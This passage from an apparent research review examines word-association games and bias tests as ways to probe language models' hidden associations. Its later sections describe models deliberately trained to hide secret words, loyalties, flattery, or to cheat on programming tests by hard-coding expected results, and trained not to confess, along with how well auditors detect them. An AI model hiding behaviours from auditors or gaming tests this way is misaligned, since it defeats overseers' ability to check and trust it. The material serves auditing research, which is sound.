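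A better experiment would give a model the same boards several times, each time describing its partner differently: as a copy of itself, a child or a chemist. Clues that change with the description reflect the model's idea of the partner. Fixing the number of targets, as Koyyalagunta and colleagues did, would remove most of the influence of risk. The auditor could then show each clue to fresh copies of the model and to other models. If only the copies find the targets, the clue probably rests on a link specific to that model. For example, Word2Vec can decode "duke" as a clue for "slug", but people most likely can't. The auditor should also shuffle the board before the copies guess, because a shared habit of picking the first words could otherwise look like a shared association.

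An experiment with people suggests that partners matter less in simpler games. Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, recruited 1,460 people for a reduced version of Codenames. Some chose an adjective as a clue to two nouns, and others saw an adjective and chose two nouns. To learn which associations people use, the researchers compared these choices with predictions from several sources. They mostly used boards on which the predictions differed as much as possible, so that each answer would be informative.

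Counts of how often an adjective and a noun occur next to each other predicted people's choices best in most comparisons. In the experiment where both roles used the same boards, the counts predicted the most common choice 59% of the time for guessers and 51% for clue-givers, compared with 44% and 38% for Word2Vec and 33% for random choice. Shen and colleagues then compared two accounts of how players choose. In the first, players choose the strongest association, and in the second, they reason about what their partner would do. The first predicted 74% of guessers' most common choices and the second at most 55%. For clue-givers, the figures were 65% and 50%.

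This is some evidence that a player's choices can reflect associations directly. But the players had only three nouns and three adjectives, got no feedback from a partner, and answered quickly. The researchers also tested only one account of how people reason about partners. A language model that deliberates at length before giving a clue could behave differently.

Choosing the most informative boards also had a drawback. In an earlier experiment, the procedure favoured adjective–noun pairs missing from the counts, and the counts predicted only 13% of clue-givers' choices. An auditor who selects questions where open models disagree most may likewise end up testing gaps in one model's data.

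### Meeting on the same word

*Word Synchronization Challenge* (Cazalets and Dambre, 2025) tests three OpenAI models in a game where two players each say a word at the same time, trying to match. If the words differ, both players see them and try again, without repeating any earlier word, for up to 20 rounds. Each model played 20 games against a copy of itself, and each mixed pair played 40.

| Pair | Games won | Average rounds |
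|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 Turbo with itself** | 100% | 3.4 |
| **GPT-4o mini with itself** | 90% | 6.1 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini** | 82.5% | 7.0 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo with itself** | 75% | 4.6 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini** | 60% | 5.1 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo** | 50% | 4.7 |

A player can win without understanding its partner. Suppose a model would answer the last two words with one reply 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%. Two copies that ignore each other will still match with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If the most likely reply has a probability of 0.9 and one other has 0.1, this rises to 0.82. A model with less varied replies will therefore tend to win sooner when paired with its copy, whatever its associations are. A pair also loses if either player repeats a word or uses one that isn't in an online dictionary, so the score partly measures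 how well the models follow the rules.

Cazalets and Dambre also studied the models' strategies by measuring the distances between words with a separate OpenAI model. Each player's new word was closer to the midpoint of the last two words than to its partner's last word, so they conclude that the models mainly tried to blend the two words. However, if three words are all equally far apart, the distance from one word to the midpoint of the other two is always about 0.87 times the distance between the words. The three models' ratios were 0.86 to 0.88, so the measurements give no evidence of blending beyond what geometry alone would produce.

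### When a good clue hides an association

Some games reward players for avoiding their strongest associations. One example is Connections, which *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (Parikh and Ghosal, 2026) adapts from a party game. One player picks a secret word and reveals its first letter. Another player thinks of any word that begins with that letter and gives a clue to it, such as "rug, sometimes flying" for "carpet". If a fellow guesser guesses that word and the player with the secret word doesn't, that player must reveal the next letter of the secret word.

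The clue must therefore get through to one player but not the other. If each has an independent chance p of solving it, the clue succeeds with probability

$$p(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. With five guessers instead of two, the best p falls to about a third, because more people have a chance to solve the clue. "Capital of France" is a poor clue for "Paris" precisely because the association is so strong. An observer who took a player's clues as its closest associations would be misled. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a game with the same tension, in which hints must reach a partner but not an interceptor.

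Parikh and Ghosal had three copies of GPT-4o play Connections with 19 secret words. The games took between 7 and 173 clues. Across all the games, 105 of 1,575 clues (7%) revealed a letter. The owner of the secret blocked 46% of the clues, and the other guesser was wrong on 47%. The clues were therefore about as hard as the formula recommends, but far fewer than 25% succeeded, probably because the players were copies and tended to solve the same clues. Clues that were very easy or very hard for everyone would have the same effect. Using different models in the three roles would help to show how much the copies' shared associations contributed.

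### Training a model on Codenames

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, tested whether training models on Codenames changes their performance on other tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,680 single turns, half giving clues and half guessing. The boards had no assassin, and most combined words from two topics, such as the ocean and food.

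To score a clue, the researchers gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fixed guesser. The reward was the share of targets Gemini found, minus the share of words to avoid that it picked, minus the share of its guesses that weren't on the board. If Gemini found three of four targets and picked one of four words to avoid, the reward was 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Reinforcement learning then made clues with high rewards more likely, so the models were learning to give clues that work well with Gemini.

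The table shows scores on three other association tasks, before and after training. In the first, the model gives one word that links three others. In the second, it lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and the score is the share of distinct words across 100 lists. The third is the New York Times puzzle also called Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
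|---|---|---|---|
| **Linking word found** | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.6% | 34.3% → 35.1% |
| **Different words in the lists** | 20.1% → 10.1% | 15.8% → 10.6% | 25.9% → 28.3% |
| **Puzzles fully solved** | 11.5% → 11.7% | 29.9% → 27.6% | 50.8% → 47.2% |

After training, all three models got slightly better at finding the linking word. The two smaller ones became much more repetitive when listing unrelated words, a common side effect of reinforcement learning. The largest model got worse at the puzzle, even though the puzzle resembles Codenames. Deshpande and colleagues found that this model reasoned for longer and more often broke the rule against using a word in two groups (17 times, compared with 7 before). With reasoning switched off, it solved 27.3% of the puzzles both before and after training.

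The lower score therefore probably came from how the model reasoned, while its ability to see the groups stayed much the same. Someone who saw only the puzzle scores could have mistaken the drop for a change in the model's concepts. The researchers didn't train comparison models on a game without word associations, so they can't say how much of any change was due to Codenames itself.

### Games and plain tasks compared

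One way to compare tasks is to count their possible answers. If a task has N possible answers, each answer gives at most log₂ N bits of information. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The table assumes that a model chooses its free associations and clues from 10,000 words.

| Task | Possible answers | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
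| **Anchored triad** | 2 | 1 |
| **Forced choice, two of 16 words** | 120 | 6.9 |
| **Codenames guess, two of 25 words** | 300 | 8.2 |
| **Free association, one word** | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| **Codenames clue** | 10,000 | 13.3 |

These are upper limits, and predictable answers give much less information. Some of the information in a clue is also about the partner and how cautious the player is. Guessing in Codenames adds little new because it is almost the same task as forced choice, which matched models' hidden states better than free association did.

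Clues are more distinctive because they have to link words that the auditor chooses. An auditor who suspects a hidden connection between a town and a project could make both targets and see what clue the model gives. If this model finds a good clue and other models can't, the auditor has a lead to follow up with plain questions.

Games also give "related" a natural meaning, because a clue is good if the partner understands it. Plain similarity questions leave that meaning open. These studies do not test whether models are less guarded in games than in direct questions.

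Wins are easy to score without human judges, but scoring only wins reduces each game to one result and discards most of the information in the moves. To recover associations, a researcher must record every clue, its intended targets and every guess, and make assumptions about how the player chooses. Games can also be expensive. Stephenson and colleagues paid $288 for 100 games with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which is more than the cost of the million numerical ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

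Most of the studies of language models scored play and did not try to recover concept structure. These include the work by Stephenson and colleagues, Cazalets and Dambre, Parikh and Ghosal, and Deshpande and colleagues, and *MINDGAMES* (2026), which uses Codenames to evaluate social and strategic reasoning. Shen and colleagues and Kumar, Steyvers and Balota (2021) did try to identify the associations behind the moves, but in people. Kumar and colleagues used Connector, a simpler variant of Codenames, and found that models of memory built from free associations and models built from text could both account for people's play, so a good fit to the moves isn't enough to choose between the two kinds of model.

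No study appears to have checked a language model's moves in such games against its hidden states. Deshpande and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of their work. With an open model, researchers could build one map of its associations from its guesses and another from its clues, then correlate each with its hidden states. Repeating the clue-giving with different partners would show how much of the mismatch comes from the model adapting to them.

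## Word association tests on closed models

Most word association tests on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude concern social bias, because developers train these models not to express it and psychologists already had a test for associations that people don't report.

### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories that share a key. In one part, a participant presses one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. Another part swaps the pairings, so that flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Someone who recognises "tulip" as a flower faster in the first part presumably associates flowers more with pleasant things. The score is based on the difference in average reaction time between the two parts. Some participants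 start with one pairing and some with the other, so that practice doesn't distort the overall result.

The best-known version uses Black and White faces. Many people who say they believe in racial equality still react faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words.

Psychologists disagree about what this difference means. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes two interpretations. The traditional one is that the test detects unconscious attitudes that people can't or won't express. The other is that people automatically learn which things tend to occur together, so someone who often reads about a group alongside crime will link the two regardless of what they believe. Programs that learn word meanings only from ordinary text show associations much like those in IAT data, which supports the second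 interpretation.

IAT scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. This could be because people hide their attitudes or because the test measures something else. Ku and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which IAT scores predicted behaviour such as how often people interact with members of a group, but other researchers dispute how useful these predictions are.

### A version for language models

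Ku and colleagues argue that closed models need a similar indirect approach, because training has made their direct answers guarded. If this training hides associations without removing them, a task that doesn't require an opinion may reveal them.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested this idea with the LLM Word Association Test. The prompt gives a model a shuffled list of words, half of them stereotypically linked to one group and half to another. The model must write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. The score is

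$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

Here a and b are the labels, X_a and X_b are the words the stereotype links to each, and N(a,X_a) is the number of words from X_a the model paired with a. In one reply, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and two of seven sciences, and "boy" with the rest. Five of the seven words paired with each label therefore fitted the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A completely stereotyped reply scores 1, an even mix scores 0, and a completely reversed reply scores −1.

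Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from IAT studies: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and disability. They tested eight models in spring 2024. The average score was 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.39 for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and 0.23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four open models ranged from 0.25 for the largest Llama 2 to 0.03 for the smallest.

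GPT-4 had done well on direct tests. When a question didn't give enough information to choose between people from different groups, it correctly said so 98% of the time. In the word task, however, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models score higher because they can hold more complex representations, which may survive later training. Small models may also score lower because they answer haphazardly, as they did with triads, and haphazard answers average about 0. A low score from a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the association.

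The table gives some of GPT-4's scores from a pilot study that ended in January 2024, from the spring replication, and from two reworded versions of the prompt.

| Stereotype | Pilot | Replication | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Black" and unpleasant words** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| **Disability** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Gender and career** | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
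| **Weight** | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| **Hispanic names** | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Arab or Muslim names** | 0.56 | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Some associations hardly changed, while others nearly vanished within months. The score was −1.00 in all 50 runs, but the reworded prompts gave slightly positive scores, so the −1.00 may reflect a scoring error. An auditor who ran only the pilot would have reported a strong bias against Hispanic names that Bai and colleagues could not reproduce.

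The score also depended on the labels. It averaged 0.71 across the eight models with words like "black" and "white", but −0.03 with family names typical of Black and White Americans. "Black" and "white" are also colours with long-standing negative and positive connotations, which could account for some of the first result. The second result doesn't show that the models had no racial bias, because the names were weak cues to race. Johnson, for example, was used as a Black name but is also common among White Americans.

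The same test has since given similar results for newer models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used it in English and Spanish on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

### How well the scores predict decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations affect a model's decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running workshops on weddings and management, and then recommended which workshop each should lead. It tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia. In other tasks, it tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. The bias was generally weaker in the decision tasks than in the word task.

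A logistic regression linked each of GPT-4's word scores to the decision that followed. The coefficient was 0.986, so each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or about 2.7. If a model with a score of 0 made stereotyped decisions half the time, one with a score of 1 would make them 73% of the time.

This link may overstate how much the test reveals about the model. GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt, so its word pairs were already in its context when it made the decision. It might have given Ben the management workshop to be consistent with having just written "Ben" after "management". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also closely resembled the word task. Running the two tasks in separate conversations would show whether the test can predict decisions without influencing them.

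The bias was also smaller when GPT-4 didn't have to choose between two people. When asked about one person at a time, it recommended science to female students 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. An association may therefore matter most when the model has to choose between two otherwise equal candidates.

To compare GPT-4's word scores with internal representations, Bai and colleagues used two of OpenAI's embedding models as a substitute for GPT-4's hidden states. These models turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers used the numbers to calculate, for example, whether "Julia" was closer than "Ben" to words about home. The correlation with GPT-4's word scores was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the embedding models are to GPT-4, so this is only indirect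 evidence about GPT-4's representations.

They therefore repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, an open model, using its hidden states. For individual prompts, they mostly found no reliable correlation. When they averaged the results by stereotype, the correlation was 0.73 at layer 13 but only 0.30, and no longer statistically significant, at the last layer. The 0.73 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 32 layers and is based on 21 stereotypes. The averages may still show roughly which stereotypes are strongest in a model's hidden states, but little can be inferred from a single reply.

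### What changes when a model reasons

GPT-4 and the other models in that study answered without reasoning first. Apsel and Jones gave the same test to newer models with and without reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced the most consistent bias. Each model answered 50 times per stereotype in each condition.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
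|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3)** | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, so o3's lower score could come from other differences in their training. The Claude result is better evidence because Apsel and Jones tested the same model with reasoning on and off. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

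Reasoning might remove the association, though not permanently, since Claude's weights were the same in both conditions. The reasoning becomes part of the text that the model processes, so it could change the hidden states from which the model answers. "Julia" and "home" might then no longer be especially close when the model chooses a name. Alternatively, they might be as close as before, but the model might divide the words evenly because its reasoning included a plan to do so.

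The differences between topics suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on whether the model detects a stereotype. Reasoning had its largest effects on the links between race and guilt and between gender and career, both well-known stereotypes. It had almost no effect for skin tone or weight, where the labels included words such as "dark" and "thin" that also describe things other than people.

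Apsel and Jones also tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly use it with bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" tends to appear with good ones. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, although they rated both kinds as about equally neutral when asked directly. Reasoning didn't significantly change these association scores for any model. If reasoning weakened associations in general, it should have weakened these too. The comparison used only eight such words, but it supports the view that reasoning mainly affects associations that developers have trained models to avoid.

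That still doesn't show whether the association is gone or the model has only corrected its answer. Researchers could track the hidden states for the names and the other words while an open model reasons. With a closed model, they could test whether reasoning also reduces bias in decisions that don't resemble the word task. Apsel and Jones did neither, and they note that the reasoning models may score lower only on this test.

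Wu, Nian and colleagues warn in *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* that stereotypes in a model's reasoning can reinforce harmful associations and lead it to wrong conclusions. A low score from a model that always reasons is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an association. A high score is stronger evidence that it has one, because the association affected the answer even though the model had a chance to correct it.

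### Objections to the test

The case for indirect tests assumes that a model has a true association, which its training conceals. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, explains the gap between direct and indirect answers differently. Later training changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompt it covers, and the effect may disappear with other kinds. On this view, GPT-4 answers the word task and the direct question differently because the training covered only one of those kinds of prompt, and its answer to the word task is no truer than its answer to the direct question.

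The size of a bias therefore also depends on which prompts researchers choose, so Jessica suggests asking how likely a task is in actual use. Few people ask a model to assign office words to Julia or Ben, but many might ask it to rank job applicants. That difference is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of harm. It matters less to an auditor looking for hidden associations, since an unusual prompt may be what reveals one.

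A model may also recognise the test. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o a version with the names Sara and John. The model paired all seven home and family words with Sara and all seven career words with John. When asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and that the right answer depended on criteria the user hadn't given. Hills repeated this more than ten times with consistent results.

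The reply shows that the model could identify the stereotype afterwards, but not that it had done so before answering. The follow-up question also prompts the model to find a fault. A model that reasons first could notice the stereotype before it answers, and newer models' training data may include the test, because the Julia and Ben prompt has been public since 2024. An auditor should therefore write new word lists and avoid famous stereotypes where possible.

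The format may also make a weak link look strong. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped name a 55% probability for every word. If it chooses each name independently according to these probabilities, its average score will be 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. If it always picks the more likely name, its score will be 1. A high score therefore shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong.

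The model also writes all its pairs in one list, so earlier pairs may influence later ones. Asking about each word in a separate conversation would prevent this. The instructions forbid any text besides the pairs, so the model cannot mark a word as fitting neither name. Adding a "neither" option would show which links the model makes only because it has to choose.

Another objection is to the word "implicit", because the IAT measures response speed while the word task only records which label a model chooses. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, argue that such choices show the result of a model's processing but not how easily the model reached it. Bai and colleagues likewise warn against comparing their scores with people's IAT scores, and say that an indirect test doesn't establish whether anything is unconscious. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation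 Over-Sensitivity* (2025) also uses associations only to diagnose behaviour, without assuming that models have anything like a human subconscious.

Lee and Lai designed a test closer to the original. They tested models that reason before answering, telling them to categorise men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then giving them one name at a time. Instead of measuring reaction time, they counted the tokens a model used to reason. In one example, a model used 64 tokens to put "Steve" under "career" and 192 to put it under "family".

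Across ten such tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B mostly used more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tokens in those cases for race and gender, but more in three tests on less sensitive topics. Lee and Lai think its safety training probably made it flag or reject some of the stereotyped pairings.

This measure suits closed models that always reason, as long as the company reports how many tokens they use. But a model may also reason for longer because an instruction seems strange or suspicious, so the token count doesn't measure the strength of an association alone. Claude's results show that caution can easily reverse the score.

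Puzzles are another way to test for associations, because they have a correct answer that doesn't depend on any stereotype. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy) uses stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and neutral versions of logic puzzles. If a model makes more mistakes when the solution goes against a stereotype, the association has affected its reasoning even though the model wasn't asked about it.

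### Measuring bias in association networks

In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) measured bias without forcing a choice between two groups. They again built networks from the free associations of people, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, and let activation spread from a starting word. People and models responded to the same cues, so the method gives both the same kind of score.

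At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes on the rest. In a simplified example, "doctor" ends up with 0.2 units of activation when the simulation starts from "woman" and 0.3 when it starts from "man", so the network links "doctor" more closely with "man".

For gender, Abramski and colleagues compared five pairs of starting words, such as "mother" and "father", on 50 stereotyped adjectives. All four networks showed gender stereotypes, and the human network showed the strongest. For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they measured whether activation from each group's name reached mostly positive or negative words. "African" had more negative associations than most other ethnic labels in all four networks. "Muslim" had fairly negative associations in the human network, but more positive associations than "Christian" in the Mistral and Llama 3 networks. Sexual orientation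 made little difference to how positive the associations were in the human network, but it did make a difference in all three models' networks.

The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases, although they couldn't compare the models with versions from before safety training. If developers did overcorrect, an auditor who uses people as the standard will find differences that come from safety training as well as differences that come from the text the models first learned from.

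The network also shows which words connect two concepts. The paths from "feminine" to "forceful" ran through several words about sex in the human network, but not in Haiku's. These paths can suggest why two concepts are linked, but each path combines replies from many separate conversations, so it doesn't show that the model itself goes through those words in order.

The results for political parties were less reliable. Words with many links collect more activation, so Abramski and colleagues had to rescale the results to correct for this. With one common method, the human network linked negative emotions more with Republicans and positive ones more with Democrats. With another, it linked all eight emotions more with Republicans, including joy and sadness. The researchers chose the first method because its results better fitted a psychological theory of emotions. That is a reasonable basis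 for choosing a method for human data, but the theory doesn't predict what a language model's associations should look like.

Free association is useful to an auditor because a model is less likely to recognise it as a test of bias. Each prompt contains a single cue, drawn from thousands of mostly ordinary ones, rather than two groups side by side. But in the open models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied, free association matched the models' hidden states much less closely than forced choice did. Abramski and colleagues didn't test whether their scores predict a model's decisions.

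## Finding planted secrets: what audits with a known answer show

If a word task suggests an odd association in a closed model, nobody outside the company can check whether it is real. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on open models that they have trained to hide a secret, such as a word or a loyalty. They count how often an auditor who doesn't know the secret finds it. As a control, they also audit the same model without the secret, where any secret the auditor reports is a false alarm.

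### A word the model never says

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play it, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each model had to work out its word from the hints. When the researchers asked for the word directly, none of the models revealed it.

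The researchers then gave each model ten prompts and showed the replies, one at a time, to a second model, which guessed the word from the hints. It guessed correctly at least once for 95% of the Taboo models. This is the audit with a known answer that most resembles the word tasks, because the second model identified a hidden concept from words associated with it, much as a guesser does in Codenames. But the Taboo models were meant to give good hints, and Cywiński and colleagues doubt that the approach would work on a model hiding an aim, which would have no reason to hint at it.

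They also looked for the word in the hidden states, using two white-box tools. The first, the logit lens, treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last one:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, and W is the table of weights that gives every token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the model whose secret was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37 and then fell before the model wrote anything. The researchers averaged the layer 32 probabilities over each reply, removed the words already in it, and took the most probable remaining word.

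The second tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few parts:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Each d_f is a fixed direction, called a feature, that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a_f is how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every hidden state. Training keeps most a_f at zero, so a person can read off the few features that are active. The autoencoder in this study had about 16,000 features. One stood for smiling and was active on many words of the "smile" model's hints.

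| Method | Guesses per reply | Models whose word it found at least once in ten replies | Replies from which it found the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second model reading the hints** | 1 | 95% | 54.5% |
| **Logit lens** | 1 | 35% | 16.5% |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | 1 | 35% | 12% |
| **Logit lens** | 5 | 75% | 35% |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | 5 | 55% | 35% |

Five guesses for each of ten replies can produce up to 50 different words per model, and an auditor would still have to decide which one was the secret. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there. An auditor who didn't know the secrets couldn't have chosen a layer this way.

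### Other secrets, and a correction

Later in the year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. New Taboo models hid the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". Another model followed instructions written in a simple code, such as an instruction to answer in Polish, but would not reveal their content. Models with the third kind of secret gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that knew which kind of secret to look for.

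On ordinary questions, the auditor usually did better when it also saw the output of white-box tools. The same output from the models before training mostly didn't help, so the tools were detecting something that the training had added. The researchers improved the sparse autoencoder's results by giving less weight to features that are active all the time:

$$\text{score}(f) = \text{average activity of } f \times \log\frac{1}{\text{share of all text on which } f \text{ is active}}$$

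With natural logarithms, a feature scores 2.8 if its average activity is 4 and it is active on half of all text, and 13.8 if its average activity is 2 and it is active on a thousandth of all text. PPMI weights free associations in a similar way.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the most effective techniques had the model continue a partly written text instead of answering a question, which required no access to hidden states. These techniques exposed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools helped less, and almost nothing worked on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, in which case its hidden states contain little trace of it. Word tasks have the same limitation, because a cue unrelated to the secret may leave no sign of it in the reply or in the hidden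 states behind it.

The researchers also corrected a problem in an earlier draft of this study, where they had trained the Taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. As a result, the Taboo models' hidden states leaned towards the secret word all the time, which made white-box tools look unrealistically effective. For the final version, they used ten times as many unrelated training examples as examples involving the secret. The first 20 Taboo models were apparently also trained without unrelated conversations, so the white-box figures in the table are probably too high as well.

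Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied the problem in 33 models, including six Taboo models. Narrow fine-tuning is further training on texts that all concern one subject. The researchers ran each model, before and after this training, on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the hidden states:

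$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{\text{texts}} \big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Here j is the position of a token, and the hidden states come from the middle layer. The texts were unrelated to the training, but the difference often revealed the subject of that training. One model had learned a preference for cats from data containing only numbers. When the researchers turned its δ into words, "cat" and "kitty" were among the most probable.

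An auditing program that was given these differences and could also send the models five prompts identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. A program that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But the advantage depended on the narrow training. When the researchers mixed the specialised text with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no program scored higher on average than the grade for naming the general subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left almost no trace.

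An auditor of a closed model couldn't use this method, because it needs hidden states from before and after the training. The result mainly shows that experiments with planted secrets can make white-box tools seem more effective than they would be on a company's model. Researchers can avoid this by studying secrets they didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does so with models that were censored by their developers.

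### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has more varied secrets. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code. They planted each behaviour in some models with sample conversations that show it, and in others with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in all.

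The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the audited model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of 12 additional tools raised this to 58.0%. This tool needed only text, and used a helper model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. Without the helper, the technique was no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor never used the technique in two thirds of the runs.

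White-box tools, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped with only some of the models. The table shows how much they changed the success rate on average, compared with ordinary chat.

| Behaviour planted with | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | +6.7 percentage points | −3.5 percentage points |
| **Conversations** | Almost no change | −3.8 percentage points |

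Tools can lower an auditor's success rate by producing false leads. One white-box tool changed a model's hidden states to make its answers more honest, but the answers then often reported faults the model didn't have. The auditor pursued these faults and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

The best tool's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on the models trained with documents. Those documents contained thousands of descriptions of the models' own behaviour, which the models could reproduce when continuing a text. On models trained with conversations and the stronger method, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a company's model picked up a hidden aim by accident, there would probably be no documents describing it, so the 58.0% figure may be too optimistic for real audits.

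None of the tools in the main comparison builds a map of associations or similarities, so the study doesn't show how much such a map would help. It could plausibly help auditors find behaviours that concern a particular subject. When models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed the auditor to that subject and raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A map showing odd associations with "regulation" might have done the same. But a map would do little to help find a model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on, because that behaviour isn't a link between concepts.

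A clue that points to the right subject isn't always enough to reveal the secret. For the models that cheat on programming tasks, the autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about coding and failed to find the cheating. An association map gives the same kind of clue, so the auditor would still have to find the specific behavior.

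### Checking a closed model for bias

Of the three main uses of word tasks on closed models, bias checks have the most direct evidence. The association tests described earlier repeatedly found stereotypes in models that gave balanced answers to direct questions, and one study linked the scores to decisions the model made in the same conversation.

The tests require little data. Apsel and Jones needed only 750 replies for each model and setting. The rate of false alarms is hard to estimate, because researchers have no large commercial models that they know to be free of a given bias. Some false alarms come from making many comparisons. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a check of 21 stereotypes would produce about one on average.

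Wording is probably a bigger source of error, since changing the prompt or the names made some scores nearly vanish. Repeating the same question doesn't help, because a misleading prompt can give the same result every time. An auditor would do better to use some of the 750 replies to test different wordings.

### Noticing that the model has changed

A company can replace or retrain the model it offers under a given name without telling customers, so an auditor's map of the model's concept associations may describe a model no longer in use. Outside tests can detect such changes quite well, and one of the most successful tests resembles free association.

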